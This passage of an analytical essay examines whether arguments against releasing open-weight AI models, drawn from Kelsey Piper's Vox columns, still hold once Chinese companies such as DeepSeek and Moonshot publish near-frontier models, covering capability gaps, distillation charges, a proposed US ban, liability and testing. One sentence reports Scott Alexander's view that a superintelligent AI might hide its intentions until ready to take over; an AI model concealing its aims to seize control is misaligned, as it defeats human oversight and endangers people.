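Piper was definite about the technical facts, saying that open release makes it "completely impossible to prevent" people from using AI for deepfake pornography, harassment and terrorism. She mostly reported other people's ideas for what to do about it. Critch suggested liability, Ladish testing and Cotra the red lines, and Piper didn't choose among them or call for a ban on open models in the February newsletter. Her sympathies were clearer when she interviewed Wiener. She told him that she struggled as a reporter to convey to people outside San Francisco that AI was "really, really big, really high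 stakes", and her questions let him answer his critics one by one.

Piper's colleagues published little about open models in particular. Sigal Samuel and Dylan Matthews shared a byline with her on a Vox article about SB 1047, which Aaronson recommended to his readers. It was probably *The AI safety bill Big Tech hates has passed the California legislature*, which opens by comparing an AI developer to a carmaker that skips safety tests and has to pay when people die. The comparison suits a closed model better than an open one, because a carmaker usually isn't responsible for what strangers do after removing the brakes. No colleague in the section is known to have argued against Piper on open release. Ghaffary, who worked for another desk, came closest to a different view.

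## Does the case against release survive when Chinese companies release their models?

Kelsey Piper's 2023 and 2024 columns were about a choice American companies could make. If Meta had kept Llama 2 private, people who wanted to misuse a model that good would have had trouble finding another. Once another company releases a comparable model, Meta prevents much less misuse by keeping its own private.

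Chinese companies now usually release their models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter and helped build a fully open model, gave a Harvard class a timeline of important open-weight releases (Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*). All four entries for 2023 come from Meta or the French company Mistral, and all four for 2026 come from China. The selection is Lambert's own and leaves out Meta's releases of August 2026, but few people would dispute the trend. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* had already found that Chinese open-weight models seemed to have caught up with or even passed the rest of the world's. It also found that many organisations in China were building them, so persuading one Chinese company to stop wouldn't bring back the conditions of 2023.

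### DeepSeek, as two Vox desks saw it

DeepSeek's R1, the subject of Piper's first column about the company, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. This is slow and expensive. Piper thought DeepSeek had gained a lot by training its model to reach quickly the answers it would have given after thinking for a long time. Earlier breakthroughs in machine learning had used the same technique, which makes rapid and cheap improvement possible.

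Piper's second column, in Vox on 31 January 2025, asked why the public had noticed R1 when it had ignored other models just as good. She compared R1 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI put on a free test site months before it launched ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 impressed Piper and others who followed AI closely, but almost nobody else heard of it until OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. *The Rise of DeepSeek*, a podcast's short summary of the column, reports that Piper attributed R1's fame largely to an interface that showed the model's reasoning, and that she wanted countries to cooperate on AI safety despite their rivalry, though a secondhand summary is weak evidence for the details. Piper posed her question without mentioning that anyone could download R1, and nothing in her opening or the summary suggests that she had changed her mind about open release.

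That week, Adam Clark Estes of the technology desk gave a different answer in Vox Media's *DeepSeek is bad for Silicon Valley* (2025). He hoped that cheap, downloadable models would let more companies compete. DeepSeek said it had spent $5.6 million on training the predecessor of its R1 model, while estimates for Llama 3.1 ran from about $100 million to $640 million. Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face told Estes that people were excited mainly because R1 was "an open model", and because it came from an unexpected place. Like Meta with Llama 2, DeepSeek published the weights but not the training data.

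Estes discussed privacy and censorship risks, not crime. DeepSeek stored American users' data on Chinese servers, and its chatbot would not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Piper had written a year earlier that open release limits the power of censorial governments, but R1 complicates that claim. Someone who downloads the weights can try to train the censorship away, but app users get the version that Chinese law requires.

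We found no article on open-weight models that Piper wrote for The Argument, a publication outside Vox, and no Future Perfect article on Kimi K3, the Chinese model that revived the debate in 2026. Such articles may exist. Even if they don't, we can't infer from their absence what Piper or Future Perfect's writers think.

### Kimi K3 and the size of the gap

Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and said its performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). With 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open-weight model so far. At first, customers could use it only through Moonshot's service, and Scientific American reported that the company stopped taking new subscriptions after three days because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.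 Chinese companies usually publish on the day of launch, so the Chinese magazine 南风窗, in *哎呀，一般一般，全球第三* (2026), saw the ten-day wait as a sign of how much more was at stake this time.

The case against release depends heavily on how far released Chinese models are behind the best closed ones. A company that keeps its weights private protects the world from their misuse for about as long as that gap, so it hardly protects anyone if the gap is two weeks rather than two years.

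When R1 came out, Estes reported a conventional view that open models were about a year behind. In August 2026, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten put the gap at about six months and said it had stayed there for several years. Neither figure comes with a calculation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. His comparison is narrower and is between countries. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who spoke of a gap of "weeks".

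To measure the gap properly, one would choose a test, find when a closed model first matched the open model's score, and count the months from then until the open model's release. The result would depend heavily on the test, and on some tasks there was no gap. According to 南风窗, K3 nearly equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at programming from a command line, and beat both that model and Claude Fable 5 at searching the web and using tools. But Moonshot's own technical report placed K3 behind both overall. This method would also understate the closed companies' lead, because it leaves out models they have built but not released.

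The risk of misuse depends on the gap in dangerous abilities, which can differ from the gap in general ability. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* cites the arrival of K3 ten weeks after Amodei's estimate as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But K3 was far weaker at hacking than its successor, K3.1 Pro, which came out about three months later. Amodei's estimate may well have been right about hacking in July but out of date by the end of October.

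The gap may also depend partly on the closed companies. Anthropic and OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. 南风窗 dismisses the charge as stale and unsupported. Microsoft and OpenAI looked into a similar suspicion about DeepSeek in 2025. If the charge against Moonshot is true, some of an American model's ability reaches the public through its paid interface even though its weights are private, and stricter control of that interface might lengthen the gap. If it is false, American companies have little influence over how quickly Chinese ones catch up.

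### The argument over a ban

In late July 2026, reports spread that the US government was again considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of smaller American technology companies signed a letter opposing any such limits, and many of the largest companies signed another. Google and OpenAI signed the large companies' letter after hesitating for a few hours, while Anthropic did not sign. Nvidia launched an alliance for open and secure AI with 37 founding members on the day Moonshot published K3's weights. By the end of the month, the government had announced no restrictions. Alexander wrote in August that parts of the Trump administration leaned against open weights because of China but had not asked for a full ban.

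Alexander describes Anthropic's statement as ambiguous, because it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" while the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A reader could take the statement as support for open models or as a case for banning the next ones. Alexander found nobody who admitted to leading a campaign for a ban.

Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objected to open weights more fiercely than the company's signature would suggest. He wrote on X that a world dominated by them could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". His wording suggests he worries more about ownership than crime, perhaps that nobody will pay to develop models that everyone can copy. That worry has some basis. Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace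 offering developers hundreds of models, and Axios quotes an investor who expects open models to handle 95% of businesses' queries eventually. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, thinks the leading American companies will be fine, and that the United States should enable open American alternatives to compete.

American businesses would mostly obey a ban, but criminals who already ignore licences would ignore it too. A ban could still restrict access to the largest models. K3's weights take up well over a terabyte even when compressed, so most users have to run it on rented machines. The government could forbid American hosting companies to offer it, though hosts in other countries could continue. A ban would have almost no effect on the small or old models that people already run themselves, which include some of those in the British reports of AI-assisted hacking.

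Alexander, who worries about AI catastrophe, observed that most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral" on a ban, and he was neutral too. He thinks open-weight AI probably can't last, but that opposing it now would use up political goodwill and fail. He would rather wait for the first serious harm, because governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly afterwards. He expects AI to make a bioterrorist twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, so the first small attack would lead to a ban before a large attack was possible. He makes an exception for a superintelligent AI that might try to take over, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready.

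Alexander admits that bioterrorism may be too rare for this to work, since there might be no attempt during the short period when AI is only moderately helpful. There is some reason to take that seriously, because K3's successor scored more than twice as high as K3 on a hacking test. A comparable jump in biological skill within three months would leave very little time for a warning.

His plan is also weak because a ban after the first attack would come too late for the models already in circulation. The ban would also be American, so Moonshot could keep publishing from Beijing. Waiting makes more sense if the United States and China would both act after a disaster, or if the dangerous models were so large that governments could control the machines that run them. Alexander's best reason for waiting is that people with an open model can use it but can't train the next one, so the closed companies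 would stay ahead and have about six months to prepare.

### What happens to each argument

The argument for a single company withholding its model has weakened the most. Withholding a model delays its misuse only until someone else publishes an equally good one. Meta would hardly delay misuse by withholding a model weaker than K3. But if Anthropic or OpenAI published the weights of its best model, anyone could use a model that good without safeguards perhaps six months sooner than they otherwise could. Software companies can fix a lot of flaws in six months, so withholding the most advanced models is still useful.

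By the same reasoning, Moonshot bears more responsibility because K3 outperformed every other open model it was tested against. Moonshot could reply that another Chinese company would soon have published something similar, and Zhipu did release a new model in August. But if every developer accepts that excuse, they can all justify releasing their models, and the total risk keeps growing even though each release seems to add little.

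Legal liability is also much less effective against Chinese companies. Andrew Critch wanted American law to hold open developers liable for serious harms, but an American court would struggle to collect damages from a company in Beijing. A strict law might even push users towards Chinese models by discouraging American companies from releasing their own. It would still apply to American businesses that host or alter a foreign model. Those businesses may be easier to identify because K3's licence requires companies that run it as a service to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue exceeds $20 million. Lambert notes that courts have hardly tested such terms.

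Piper's point that nobody can recall a released model applies to K3 as fully as it did to Llama 2. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), the US government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models temporarily withdrawn in June 2026. It could do so because the weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled. After 27 July, neither the US nor the Chinese government could do the same with K3. This protects businesses that depend on K3 as well as anyone who misuses it.

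The reasons for testing a model before release also apply to Chinese developers, but the tests would have to be enforced differently. Jeffrey Ladish and Ajeya Cotra proposed testing with American companies in mind, and no American agency can make Moonshot wait for a result. Outsiders could have tested K3 through the paid service during the ten days before Moonshot published the weights, but only Moonshot or the Chinese government could have acted on what they found. Tests of closed American models can now also give governments advance warning. If open models really are about six months behind, anyone will probably be able to download a model with the same dangerous abilities about half a year after they appear in a closed one. Governments could use that time to protect hospitals or screen orders for dangerous biological materials, but only if the closed companies report their results promptly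 and honestly.

Cotra's argument that some systems are too dangerous to build at all isn't mainly about open release, and a foreign competitor doesn't make such a system safer. But an American rule against training one would leave Chinese companies free to go ahead, unless they relied heavily on copying American models. The Chinese government backs the development of open-weight models, according to Stanford HAI, and presumably has enough influence over its companies to set limits if it wanted to. Red lines like Cotra's would therefore need an agreement between the two governments, with some way for each to check what the other's companies were training.
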